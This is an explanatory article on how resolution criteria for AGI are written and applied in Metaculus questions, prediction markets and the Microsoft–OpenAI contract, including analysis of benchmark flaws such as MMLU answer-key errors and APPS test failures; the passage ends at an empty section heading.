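# Resolution criteria for AGI in forecasting questions and commercial contracts

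## What resolution criteria are and why AGI is hard to write them for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence as broadly capable as a person. The term has no agreed precise definition, and most conversations don't need one. But when points, money or legal rights depend on whether AGI has arrived, the people involved have to write down beforehand what will count. Forecasting websites score users on their predictions of when AGI will arrive, and prediction markets pay traders who guess right. For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to the technology of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, once OpenAI reached AGI.

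Resolution criteria are the written conditions that settle a forecasting question or market, together with how to apply them. A question "resolves" when a resolver (a person, a committee or a procedure) compares the conditions with what has happened and records the outcome. Ordinary words are seldom precise enough for this on their own. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether Waymo, a robotaxi company, will "expand" to London. A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they would come months apart. The term "AGI" is much more ambiguous than "expand".

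### Questions, markets and contracts

Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks its users for probabilities and scores them afterwards. A yes-or-no question has the form "Will X happen by date Y?". A date question has the form "When will X occur?", and forecasters spread their probability over possible dates. A date question resolves to the day the conditions were first met, even if conclusive evidence turns up later. Metaculus administrators decide how questions resolve, except that for a few unusually important questions the site appoints a Resolution Council of one or more people to decide.

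Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret the text differently, they have been forecasting different things, and one of them will probably score badly through no fault of their own. Administrators resolve a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish the facts, and annul it when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. AGI questions mainly risk annulment, because everyone might be able to use the disputed system and still not know whether it meets the criteria.

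In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on an outcome. Kalshi, an American exchange, sets a settlement value of $1.00 in its contract terms, so a contract trading at 26 cents implies a chance of about 26%. Markets can split a question about a date into several yes-or-no contracts, such as before 2027, before 2028 and before 2030. Platforms differ in who resolves a contract. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the exchange determines the result using the contract's rules and a source named in the contract in advance. Polymarket relies on an outside procedure, the UMA oracle. According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, the wait is two hours or more if nobody objects, and days or weeks if a dispute escalates. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the market's creator resolves it, and moderators let a doubtful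 decision stand if the creator can defend it.

A contract trigger poses a yes-or-no question whose answer changes the parties' rights or payments. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the best-known case back to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" with Microsoft as its preferred partner. One of the parties, a court or an outside body may decide whether a trigger has been met. Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI, and they let the arrangement lapse in April 2026. Unlike most forecasters, the parties to a contract can often influence the event, and they stand to gain or lose depending on how the contract is interpreted.

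### What a person who expects AGI expects to see

All these texts need an operational definition, one that names what to observe or measure to decide whether a term applies. The idea owes its name to the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman. He produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where no known instrument could measure it. In 1927 he proposed that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations by which people measure it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts. Strictly, then, a length read off a ruler and a length inferred from the travel time of light are two concepts. Physicists may use one name for both because the results agree wherever both methods work.

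If one question measures AGI by exams and another by company profits, Bridgman would say they measure two different concepts. Nobody has yet shown that the two measurements agree.

Philosophers have mostly rejected the strong form of Bridgman's view. People mean more by "length" than any single procedure captures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits Donald Gillies with the objection that if the procedure were the whole meaning, it would make no sense to ask whether the procedure was a good one. Forecasters need to ask this about their criteria, so the criteria are better understood as a proxy, something measurable that stands in, well or badly, for what they want to know.

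The operational definition draws on an older empiricist idea, that a belief should tell its holder what to expect. *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with the puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if no one can hear it. One person says it does because the air vibrates, and another says it doesn't because no brain processes any hearing. Both expect a recorder left by the tree to make the same recording, and both expect to find the trunk in the same place afterwards, so they disagree only about what to call a "sound".

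People can also disagree about AGI only because they define it differently. Suppose two engineers agree that AI systems in 2030 will write nearly all commercial software and find new proofs in mathematics, but still fail to run a household or learn a trade on the job as an apprentice does. One of them calls this AGI and the other does not. They expect the same observations, so a bet between them on "AGI by 2030" would be about the definition of AGI. Conversely, two people who both predict "AGI by 2030" may expect quite different things, in which case their agreement means little.

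Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the clairvoyance test, a check associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitely whether the event had occurred. "Will AGI exist by 2030?" fails because a clairvoyant who saw every machine and everything it did would still have to ask what the questioner meant by "AGI". *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for writers of technical questions, gives "AGI" as one of its two examples of an ambiguous term.

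### The OpenAI Charter, word by word

OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Before two people could bet on this definition, they would have to agree on how to interpret almost every word in it, even though its references to performance and economic value make it sound close to measurable.

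| Word | What the bettors would have to settle |
|---|---|
| highly | How much human help, per task or per week, disqualifies a system |
| autonomous | Whether the system must choose and plan its tasks or only carry them out unaided |
| systems | Whether a single system must do it all, or a collection of specialised ones will do |
| outperform | Better in quality, speed or cost, and on what share of attempts |
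| humans | The average adult, the typical worker in the occupation or the best one, and with which tools |
| most | More than half of what: tasks, occupations, hours or wages |
| economically valuable | Valued at whose prices, in which year, and whether unpaid care counts |
| work | Whether physical labour counts, and jobs in which customers want a person |

These choices interact. For example, whether machines do "most" of the "economically valuable" work can depend on which year's wages are used to measure value. When machines take over a kind of work and do it cheaply, the wages people earn from it tend to fall, so at current wages that work becomes a smaller share of the total. At 2018 wages, the same machines might have passed the halfway mark much earlier. Neither base year is wrong, and the Charter doesn't specify which to use.

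OpenAI wrote the Charter to state its purpose, which a company can do without settling any of this. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes the aim differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a phrase that doesn't mention work or autonomy. Problems arise when someone uses a mission statement in a contract. As Willison remarks, an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something a little more concrete.

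### Four devices

Most working criteria for AGI replace the definition with something easier to check. Some use a fixed list of tasks that a system must pass, as in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Others rely on a company announcing that it has achieved AGI, as in the Polymarket contract reproduced in ClearMarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. Some set an economic threshold, such as the profits of about $100 billion reported from the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement. Others have a person or panel examine the system and decide.

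These types of criteria differ a good deal in how much work they take to apply. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, though it makes exceptions for important ones. Checking for an announcement easily fits within that limit. A battery of tests may require someone to organise a trial that no laboratory has a reason to hold, so the forecast depends partly on whether anyone does. Relying on an arbiter's judgement lets the question writer leave the hard words undefined. However, Gil (2021) points out in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that forecasters must then predict what the arbiter will decide, which is often less interesting than the original subject and sometimes harder.

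### Too loose and too strict

A criterion can be so loose that a system few people would call AGI satisfies it, or so strict that it remains unsatisfied after most people would say AGI has arrived. Both problems also occur in questions on other subjects. *Best practices for question writing* adapts a real question about whether an incident would cause loss of life in the South China Sea. The question was meant to be about conflict between states, but it would have resolved "yes" if a warship had accidentally run over a fishing boat. Gil describes an overly strict criterion, used by the exchange Tradesports for a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The market relied on the US Department of Defense for confirmation. North Korea launched a missile, but the department declined to comment, so the market resolved "no".

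Adding a condition to a loose criterion tends to make it too strict. Suppose a small firm promises its software supplier a bonus on the day that an AI "can do the bookkeeper's job". The firm first requires the AI to pass the bookkeepers' certification exam. A program passes within months, but it cannot cope with a customer who has paid the same invoice twice, and nobody in the office would call it a bookkeeper. The firm then adds that the AI must also keep the accounts for a full year without a correction, which rules out that program. Two years later another program does everything the old bookkeeper did, and makes four mistakes a year where the bookkeeper made ten. The office treats it as the bookkeeper, but the supplier never gets the bonus because the accounts still need corrections each year.

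The pattern is partly a matter of logic. Criteria are too loose to the extent that they admit systems a given reader wouldn't call AGI, and too strict to the extent that they exclude systems the reader would. Adding a condition can exclude more systems but can never admit new ones. It may therefore make the criteria less loose, but it can't make them less strict and may well make them stricter. Adding an alternative way to qualify (pass the exam *or* keep the accounts) has the reverse effect. To reduce both errors, the firm would have to replace its condition with one that matches the job more closely, such as making no more mistakes than the last bookkeeper did.

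The firm could write that condition because it had a bookkeeper to compare with. Writers of AGI criteria have no such comparison, because readers disagree about which systems count as AGI. Everyone involved in the missile market could see that the rule's wording no longer matched its purpose, but when a system meets a set of AGI criteria, some readers will call the result premature and others will call it overdue. A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, resolves according to whether its creator would feel comfortable calling the system that settles the Metaculus question AGI. Its few traders have put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%.

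A small change in how strict a criterion is can also greatly change the forecast date. *Best practices for question writing* compares asking when machines could do 100% of jobs with asking when they could do 99.999%. The two dates might be far apart because a few unusual occupations resist automation for mundane reasons, and a forecaster answering the 100% version would spend their effort on those occupations.

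Resolution criteria for AGI are even harder to write when a question stays open for decades. The Metaculus question on general AI opened in August 2020 and is set to close in December 2199. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question after it opens, because people have already made forecasts based on the old wording. The question's writers therefore had to decide in 2020 what would still look like general intelligence to readers decades later, without knowing the order in which machines would acquire different abilities.

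A writer could deliberately leave the wording a little loose and trust a good arbiter to follow its spirit. Gil thinks this is reasonable where a precise text would probably miss the point, provided that forecasters trust the arbiter and can guess how that person thinks. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, treats the difficulty as a general trade-off between rigor and relevance, in which questions that resolve cleanly tend to concern small things. He suggests asking a cluster of small questions, each of which shifts opinion on the large one a little. That would suit a forecaster, who can work with a separate date for each ability, but it would have been less useful to Microsoft and OpenAI, whose agreement needed a single date.

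## The two main Metaculus questions and how their conditions combine

Metaculus' two main AGI questions partly resemble Tetlock's cluster of small questions, since each breaks a large subject into four narrower conditions. But users forecast a single date, the first on which one system meets all four, rather than forecasting each condition separately.

The weak AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), came first. The username "Anthony" evidently belongs to Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who co-founded Metaculus. The general AI question followed seven months later and has more demanding criteria.

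| | Weak AGI question | General AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Anthony Aguirre | Matthew Barnett |
| Opened | 18 January 2020 | 23 August 2020 |
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio |
| First exam | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | 90% mean accuracy on MMLU (earlier text: also at least 75% in every subject) |
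| Second exam | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level APPS programming problems, counting only the first answer |
| Practical task | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions |
| Standard of comparison | "a typical college-educated human" | "at least some humans" |

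In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial test, the judges are told to ask questions that expose the machine. The Loebner Prize was a contest that used such tests. Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

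The weak question describes its tasks as ones that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. This slightly overstates what such a person can do, because about three-quarters of students fall short of the SAT score the question requires. The general question describes each task as one that at least some people can do, and they can be different people for different tasks. Someone who scores 90% across 57 subjects, solves nine in ten interview-level programming problems and builds model cars would be unusual, and perhaps nobody meets all four conditions. A resolver would apply the four conditions rather than these descriptions of human ability.

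### What counts as one system

Both questions require "a single unified software system", which excludes systems "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tasks. Without this rule, a developer could put a chatbot, a mathematics solver and a game-playing program behind one menu and claim to have a general AI. To show that it is unified, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game or builds the car.

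The rule also prevents conditions met by different systems from being combined. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, judged that AI had met all of the weak question's four conditions except the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. These are three different OpenAI models, so the list doesn't establish that any one system has met all three conditions. A newer model could probably meet them, but somebody has to demonstrate it or its developer has to vouch for it. By the time a model finishes the Atari game, its developer may see little reason to test it on the Winograd schemas, which earlier models passed years before.

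Both questions date from 2020, before language models routinely used tools, so applying the rule to current systems takes some interpretation. A model that uses a calculator, or writes a short program to check its algebra, most likely satisfies it. The calculator is not a specialised SAT system, any more than a student's calculator is, and the model can still explain what it did. Both questions also refer to a "software system", which is a broader term than "model". On an ordinary reading, a model and the program that runs it make up one software system.

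The rule is harder to apply to agent programs, which give a language model a place to keep notes, pass its commands to other software and return the results. A program that would work equally well for booking a flight raises little objection. But a developer might add a module that reads the screen of Montezuma's Revenge, labels the ladders and skulls, and gives the model a map of the rooms. That module would specialise in one of the four tasks, which the rule excludes. It would probably also violate the separate requirement that the system learn the game from visual input alone.

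Some cases are less clear. A model might write a training program, use it to teach a small neural network the game in 90 hours of play, and then let that network explore the rooms. The network would be a specialised sub-system, but the general system would have built it. This probably counts, since the rule's stated purpose is to require one system "applicable to many problems", and a system that can train a player for one game can presumably do so for others. A strict resolver could reasonably disagree. The general question raises a similar doubt about a robot in which a language model plans the assembly and a separate network moves the arms.

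Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* referred to the Metaculus question. One trader bet "no" because of the game and the unified-system requirement. Another thought AI had already met every condition except the Turing test and unification, and called unification "somewhat subjective".

The rule also has a gap, because a developer could train one neural network on only the four tasks. The network would have no separable parts, and it could talk about its SAT answers and describe the screen as it played, yet it might be useless for anything else. Its explanations wouldn't need to be accurate either, because both texts state that introspection is not required. A resolver could still reject such a system for not being applicable to many problems, but none of the four conditions tests for that. The danger seems small in practice, since developers have much stronger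 reasons to build models that people can use for other things.

### The latest of four dates

When several conditions must all hold, the last one to be met sets the date. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which AI first meets each condition, the question can't resolve to any date before the latest of them:

T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

The two sides would be equal if different systems could meet different conditions. Because a single system has to meet all four, T may be later than all four dates.

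Forecasters can easily underestimate how much requiring all four conditions can lower the probability. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of meeting each condition by the end of 2030. If the four are independent, so that meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting the others, the chance of meeting all four by then is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that AI meets either all of them or none, the chance is 80%. It could be as low as 20% if AI never missed two conditions at once, because the four separate 20% chances of failure would then add up to 80%.

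The four conditions are probably partly correlated. General progress in AI helps with exams, conversation and games alike, which pushes the four dates together, but each condition also has its own difficulties. Suppose there is a 75% chance that progress is fast, in which case AI has a 95% chance of meeting each condition by the end of 2030. If progress is slow, the chance for each is only 35%. Each condition then has an 80% chance overall (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35). If the conditions are otherwise independent, the chance of meeting all four is 0.75 × 0.95⁴ + 0.25 × 0.35⁴, or about 61%. Multiplying the four 80% figures together would give an estimate 20 percentage points too low, and using 80% for all four together would give one almost as far too high.

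The same arithmetic applies to medians. If each of four independent conditions has a 50% chance of being met by a certain date, the chance that AI has met all four by then is only about 6%. For the chance of meeting all four to reach 50%, each condition has to reach about 84%. Suppose AI is equally likely to meet each condition at any time in the ten years from January 2027. The median date for each condition is then January 2032, but the median for meeting all four is the middle of 2035. A forecaster who estimates a date for each condition and averages the four will therefore predict too early a date, unless the conditions are closely correlated.

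The correlation between conditions matters little once one condition is clearly behind the others. If three conditions are each 99% likely by some date and the fourth is 50% likely, the chance of all four is about 49% if they are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the fourth. If Mollick's tally is right, the weak question has reached that stage, and Metaculus' date for "weakly general AI" is mostly a forecast of when a suitable language model will explore 24 rooms of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge.

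It is hard to predict which condition will be met last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, sensibly argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the weak question's four conditions because it is the only one that involves an opponent. Less than three years later, Mollick counted the Turing test as passed and the game as the only condition left. The delay in meeting the game condition may be weak evidence of how difficult general intelligence is, since few developers of language models have much to gain from that game.

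The unified-system rule acts as a fifth condition. If a resolver has an 80% chance of accepting a system as unified, independent of the other conditions, the 41% falls to 33%. A sixth condition is that somebody demonstrates the result or credibly vouches for it.

### Who decides that the conditions are met

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) is dated to when the weak question opened, but it preserves the question's text as of March 2023. Under that text, the question can resolve if someone directly demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or if the developers of an existing system make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them. If people dispute whether the system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts "chosen in good faith by him" decide by majority vote.

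In an earlier text of the general question, Metaculus makes the vote of the author and two experts a third route to resolution, alongside the demonstration and the developers' statement, and the question resolves by whichever comes first. The panel could therefore decide that a system meets the criteria without waiting for a dispute, even if nobody had run the tests and the developer had said nothing. Extra routes like this make a question easier to satisfy, which partly offsets the strictness of having four conditions.

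The developer's statement matters because it can take the place of running the tests, and no company has an obvious reason to stage a two-hour adversarial Turing test and then have its system build a model Ferrari. However, the developer also gains the most from the publicity. The wording offers some protection, since the statement has to be credible and address these criteria. A chief executive who announces "we have built AGI" hasn't said that the system can pass the four tests, so the announcement alone shouldn't resolve either question.

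These arrangements do not quite fit the site's general rule that only administrators can resolve questions, though presumably the administrators would record whatever the panel decided. The administrators also judge whether a Turing test for the general question was well designed. The text does not say how to replace an author who has lost interest or left the site, which could easily happen with a question scheduled to stay open until the end of the 22nd century.

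Organisations and tests can disappear as well. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the prize itself, and the site resolved it as ambiguous after the contest lapsed. The weak AGI question is safer in this respect because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal. If a source becomes defunct, obsolete or inadequate, Metaculus' general policy is that administrators try to find a functional equivalent, unless the question's text rules it out. They would have to decide what counts as equivalent, and two Turing tests can differ greatly in difficulty.

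### Changes made after forecasting began

Metaculus has changed the text of both questions while people were forecasting on them. The most visible change was to the title of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. An old web address for the question still contains the original title, which referred to the first "artificial general intelligence system". By March 2023 the title had become "weakly general" and the text defined an "AI system" instead. The new title is more modest and fits the conditions better. Metaculus resolves questions by their criteria, so the change didn't alter what a careful forecaster was predicting, but anyone who had relied on the original title alone had been forecasting a different event.

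Two other changes did affect the criteria. The March 2023 text of the weak question required the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, although developers could use other mathematics problems. Copies from 2026 no longer contain this limit, so Metaculus removed it at least three years after the question opened. It probably did so because nobody outside a company could check the limit, as developers seldom publish a full list of their training data. One trader on Manifold expected that every current model had seen SAT questions, and that no developer would bother to exclude them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". With the limit in place, an otherwise qualifying model might have failed because it had trained on too many SAT exams, or its status might have stayed uncertain indefinitely.

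The general question no longer requires a score of at least 75% in every MMLU subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from 15 March 2026, includes only the 90% mean. Its link to the model car leads to a web page archived on 9 January 2025, so somebody revised that part of the text on or after that date and may have removed the 75% minimum at the same time.

The floor had required a system to score at least 75% in each of 57 subjects, within a question that already required several conditions to be met together. If a system has a 99% chance of clearing 75% in any given subject, and the subjects are independent, its chance of clearing all 57 is only about 56%. Enough wrong answers in the official key for a single subject could have kept the whole question from resolving. Without the floor, a system could get every question in one subject wrong and still reach a 90% mean, provided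 it averaged 91.6% in the other 56. This noticeably weakens a condition meant to measure "diverse fields of expertise", although a model that averages 90% is unlikely to do very badly in any one subject.

Because both edits only removed a requirement, they can bring the resolution date forward or leave it unchanged, but they can't delay it. An earlier date can hurt the scores of forecasters who took the removed requirement into account. Suppose that in 2021 a forecaster expects AI to satisfy everything in the general question by 2028 except the 75% floor, which she expects to take until 2031, so she puts most of her probability on 2031. Metaculus then removes the floor, and the question resolves to 2028. She scores badly even though she was right about every part of the text she read, while a forecaster who overlooked the floor and chose 2028 scores well. She can update her forecast once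 she notices the edit, but Metaculus scores forecasts for each day they stand, so the years before the edit still count against her.

Metaculus considers edits to open questions most appropriate when a question hasn't been open long, when its criteria conflict, or when a clarification adds detail without substantially changing the meaning. Neither dropping the SAT limit nor dropping the floor clearly meets these conditions. The case for dropping the SAT limit is still fairly strong, because otherwise the question might have been resolved as ambiguous, and nobody would have received a score. The case for dropping the floor is weaker, because anyone with a model's subject scores could check it, and removing it made the criteria easier to meet without making them clearer. The best defence would be that errors in the exam made some subjects unfair.

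The edits also make forecasts harder to compare over time. The community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so forecasts made under the old text and never updated gradually lose influence. A change in the predicted date from one year to the next can therefore reflect new text as well as new opinions about AI. Metaculus could have avoided this by leaving the old question unchanged and opening a new one with better wording, but that would have broken the continuous record and split the forecasters between two pages.

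Loosening a condition can also make existing systems qualify. Both questions resolve to the day the qualifying system and its capabilities first became public. If only the limit on SAT exams disqualified a 2025 model, removing that limit in 2026 would make the weak question resolve to a date in 2025.

Metaculus still listed both questions as open on 26 October 2026, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027 for the weak question and 8 November 2030 for the general one. Forecasters had put a quarter of their combined probability for the weak question on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of that probability probably comes from people who haven't updated their forecasts. The rest could come from people who think a qualifying system is already public but nobody has yet shown that it meets the conditions.

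## Exams and coding benchmarks as conditions

Part of the doubt about whether a qualifying system already exists comes from four written tests, two in each question. For most of them, it is hard to name the day on which a general system first reached the required score, even though they should be the easiest conditions to check because each produces a single number.

### The weak question: pronouns and school mathematics

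The weak question requires 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the original challenge in 2010. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. Both sentences have the same grammar, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of how objects fit into containers.

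In the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, held in 2016, the best program scored 58%, when guessing would give about 50%. By November 2019 a system had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). The weak question opened two months later, and this result is probably why its author asked for a "robust" version of the challenge.

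Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, built a harder test. They paid online workers to write new pairs of sentences, then trained simple classifiers to guess the answers from a language model's numerical representation of each sentence. They discarded any item that the classifiers guessed too reliably, because something other than common sense was giving the answer away. In one discarded pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". A solver could answer by matching the cheerful word with the thing the monkey loved. In an item that survived, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, and the solver must choose which of them had less time to get ready for school. The score is the share of these two-way choices that the system gets right. People scored 94% and the best system 79.1%, so in January 2020 a 90% threshold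 looked demanding but fair.

According to Kocijan and colleagues, a system called UNICORN later scored 91.2%, but its developers had trained it specifically on common-sense questions, so it was hardly the general system the weak question describes. GPT-4, which was much more general, scored 87.5%. In a tally relayed by Blockchain.News, Mollick credits GPT-3, an earlier and weaker model, with meeting this condition. That is hard to accept if the test is WinoGrande, though he may have meant the original 273 sentences.

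The score also depends on who runs the test. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's figure of 83.7% for its model Gemma 2 27B, but its own test on the public validation questions gave only 66%. Rewording the sentences so that the blank came at the end lowered the model's score to 56%, and every other model tested also did worse. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, since the paper also changed which words' probabilities it compared. Still, a resolver would have to decide whether a model that loses ten points to rewording has passed a "robust" test.

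The weak question's other exam is the mathematics section of an SAT, the American university entrance test, from about 2015 to 2020. A typical item might describe a plumber who charges $40 for a visit plus $35 an hour, and ask how many hours would produce a bill of $145. Others involve reading a graph or finding an angle in a diagram. The number of correct answers is converted to a score from 200 to 800, and the system must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students, which was 600 in 2016. The format added to the difficulty in 2020, because the system has to work from images of the exam pages and the leading language models accepted only text.

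OpenAI reported a score of 700 for GPT-4 in March 2023. But it gave the model the questions as text and added images only where a question needed them. That isn't quite the test the weak question describes, so the score doesn't establish that GPT-4 met the condition. Later models routinely read photographed pages and can almost certainly meet it.

### The general question: 57 subjects and 3,000 programs

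Both exams in the general question come from groups led by Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley. Their papers appeared in September 2020 and May 2021, after the question opened, so somebody must have added these two conditions later.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions with four options each. An easy one asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100. A hard one describes a patient with low calcium after a thyroid operation and asks which damaged blood vessel explains it. The score is the share of answers that match the key. Guessing gives 25%, online workers without special training got 34.5%, and GPT-3 got 43.9%.

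The test was difficult because of its breadth, since few people know both virology and contract law. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human candidates where they had exam data and an educated guess where they didn't. The 90% threshold therefore requires roughly matching a top candidate in every subject.

Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU in December 2023. According to *Gemini* (2023), the company's report on the model, it answered each question 32 times and took the majority answer when the majority was large enough. With a single answer per question, it scored 84.0%. The MMLU condition doesn't limit the number of attempts, and the vote doesn't use the answer key, so a resolver could reasonably accept the higher score. DeepSeek reported 90.8% for its model R1 in January 2025 without such a vote, so the dispute now affects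 only the date on which the condition was met.

The programming test, APPS, consists of 10,000 problems that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) gathered from public practice websites for *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. Metaculus requires a "top-1 strict accuracy" of 90% on the 3,000 test problems at "interview level", the kind that a software company might set a job applicant.

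In one APPS problem, a program receives a string of digits and must count the runs of neighbouring digits that form an even number, counting repeats separately. For 1234 the answer is 6 (2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234). Suppose a model writes a program that counts identical runs only once. It gets 1234 right, but for 2244 it returns 8 instead of 10. If only one of the problem's 18 hidden tests contains a repeated run, the program passes 17 tests but gets no credit, because strict accuracy requires it to pass all of them. "Top-1" means that the model submits one program per problem. Under a top-5 rule, it could submit five and get credit if any of them passed every test. To meet the condition, a model has to solve 2,700 of the 3,000 problems at the first attempt.

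This was a remote prospect in 2021, when the best interview-level score in the APPS paper was 0.7% and GPT-3 solved one problem out of 3,000. The highest interview-level score in the 2025 survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* was 55.0%, for GPT-4 with a method that has the model revise its own programs. Current models are much better programmers than GPT-4, but a resolver would need an actual score on the benchmark to settle the question.

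### Wrong answers in the key

A system can know the right answer to an exam question and still be marked wrong if the question or its answer key is faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions in each of the exam's 57 subjects. The experts judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether that option matched the key. Where they could, they traced the question to its original source. They found faults in more than 9% of the questions they checked. The larger subjects tended to have lower fault rates, so the estimate for the whole exam is 6.49%.

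Virology was by far the worst subject. The experts found faults in 57% of its questions, and the answer key was wrong in about a third of them. One faulty question involves sending the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

A perfect virologist would answer the 43 sound questions in every 100 correctly and, by guessing, match the answer key on about 14 of the other 57, for a total of roughly 57%. The ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60% overall, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. All ten would have failed the old rule of 75% in every subject, which Metaculus has since dropped, largely because of the answer key. To reach 75%, a model that answered every sound question correctly would still have had to match the key on 32 of the 57 faulty ones, and memorising the key would have helped with that much more than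 knowing more virology.

Faulty answer keys didn't explain every low score. In college chemistry, only three of the ten models reached 75% even on the sound questions. A model can also fail a subject by declining to answer. With its safety filters on, Google's Gemini Pro responded to only 28% of the questions on human sexuality, according to *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023).

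The errors make a 90% average harder to reach, but not impossible. If every question counts equally and a model matches the answer key on a quarter of the faulty questions, it needs about 94.5% on the sound ones to average 90% overall. But the condition refers to the mean "across all tasks", which suggests that every subject counts equally. The faulty share is then above 9%, and the model needs more than 96% on the sound questions. The choice of calculation could therefore determine whether a system near the bar passes.

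The hidden tests in APPS can also give wrong results. Some problems have only two tests, and one early model passed 12 of these. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the 12 programs by hand and found that eight were wrong. They put the rate of such errors below 1%, but they divided by all 886 problems with two tests, most of which the model had failed. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how often a wrong but plausible program passes. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) also reports many false passes on APPS.

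False passes make the condition easier to meet, but false failures could make it impossible. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that in CodeContests, a similar collection, 35 of 122 problems have supposedly correct solutions that fail the tests. One cause is that some problems have several correct outputs but the tests accept only one. If APPS had the same share of such problems, a perfect programmer might score as little as 71%. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that APPS had none, because its tests come from websites with many users. They may be right, but until a system scores 90%, we can't rule out that the score is unattainable.

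### Questions in the training data

Language models learn from web text that may include the exam. The MMLU questions came from free online sources, and the APPS problems came from public websites that also carried solutions. Gevers and colleagues note that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the original Winograd sentences. Since Metaculus dropped the SAT limit, none of the four conditions restricts the training data, so a system that had memorised the answers would satisfy their wording.

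It is less clear how much memorisation inflates scores. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They took this as possible evidence of memorisation, since a model that worked out the right answer should not match a wrong key. The law result can also be explained without memorisation, because many of the law questions don't state that American law applies, and a model that answers under American law will match the key.

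For WinoGrande, by contrast, Gevers and colleagues concluded that memorisation had little effect. They compared results on the original Winograd sentences, which models had certainly seen, with results on WinoGrande test questions, which the models had probably not seen. Sakaguchi and colleagues had kept the test answers private, which seems to have worked. For APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that memorisation couldn't explain everything, because models did worse on harder problems, whereas pure recall would have produced similar scores at every difficulty level. That argument was reasonable for the weak models of 2021, but it doesn't rule out a later model that remembers some solutions and works out the rest.

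### Benchmarks that laboratories stop reporting

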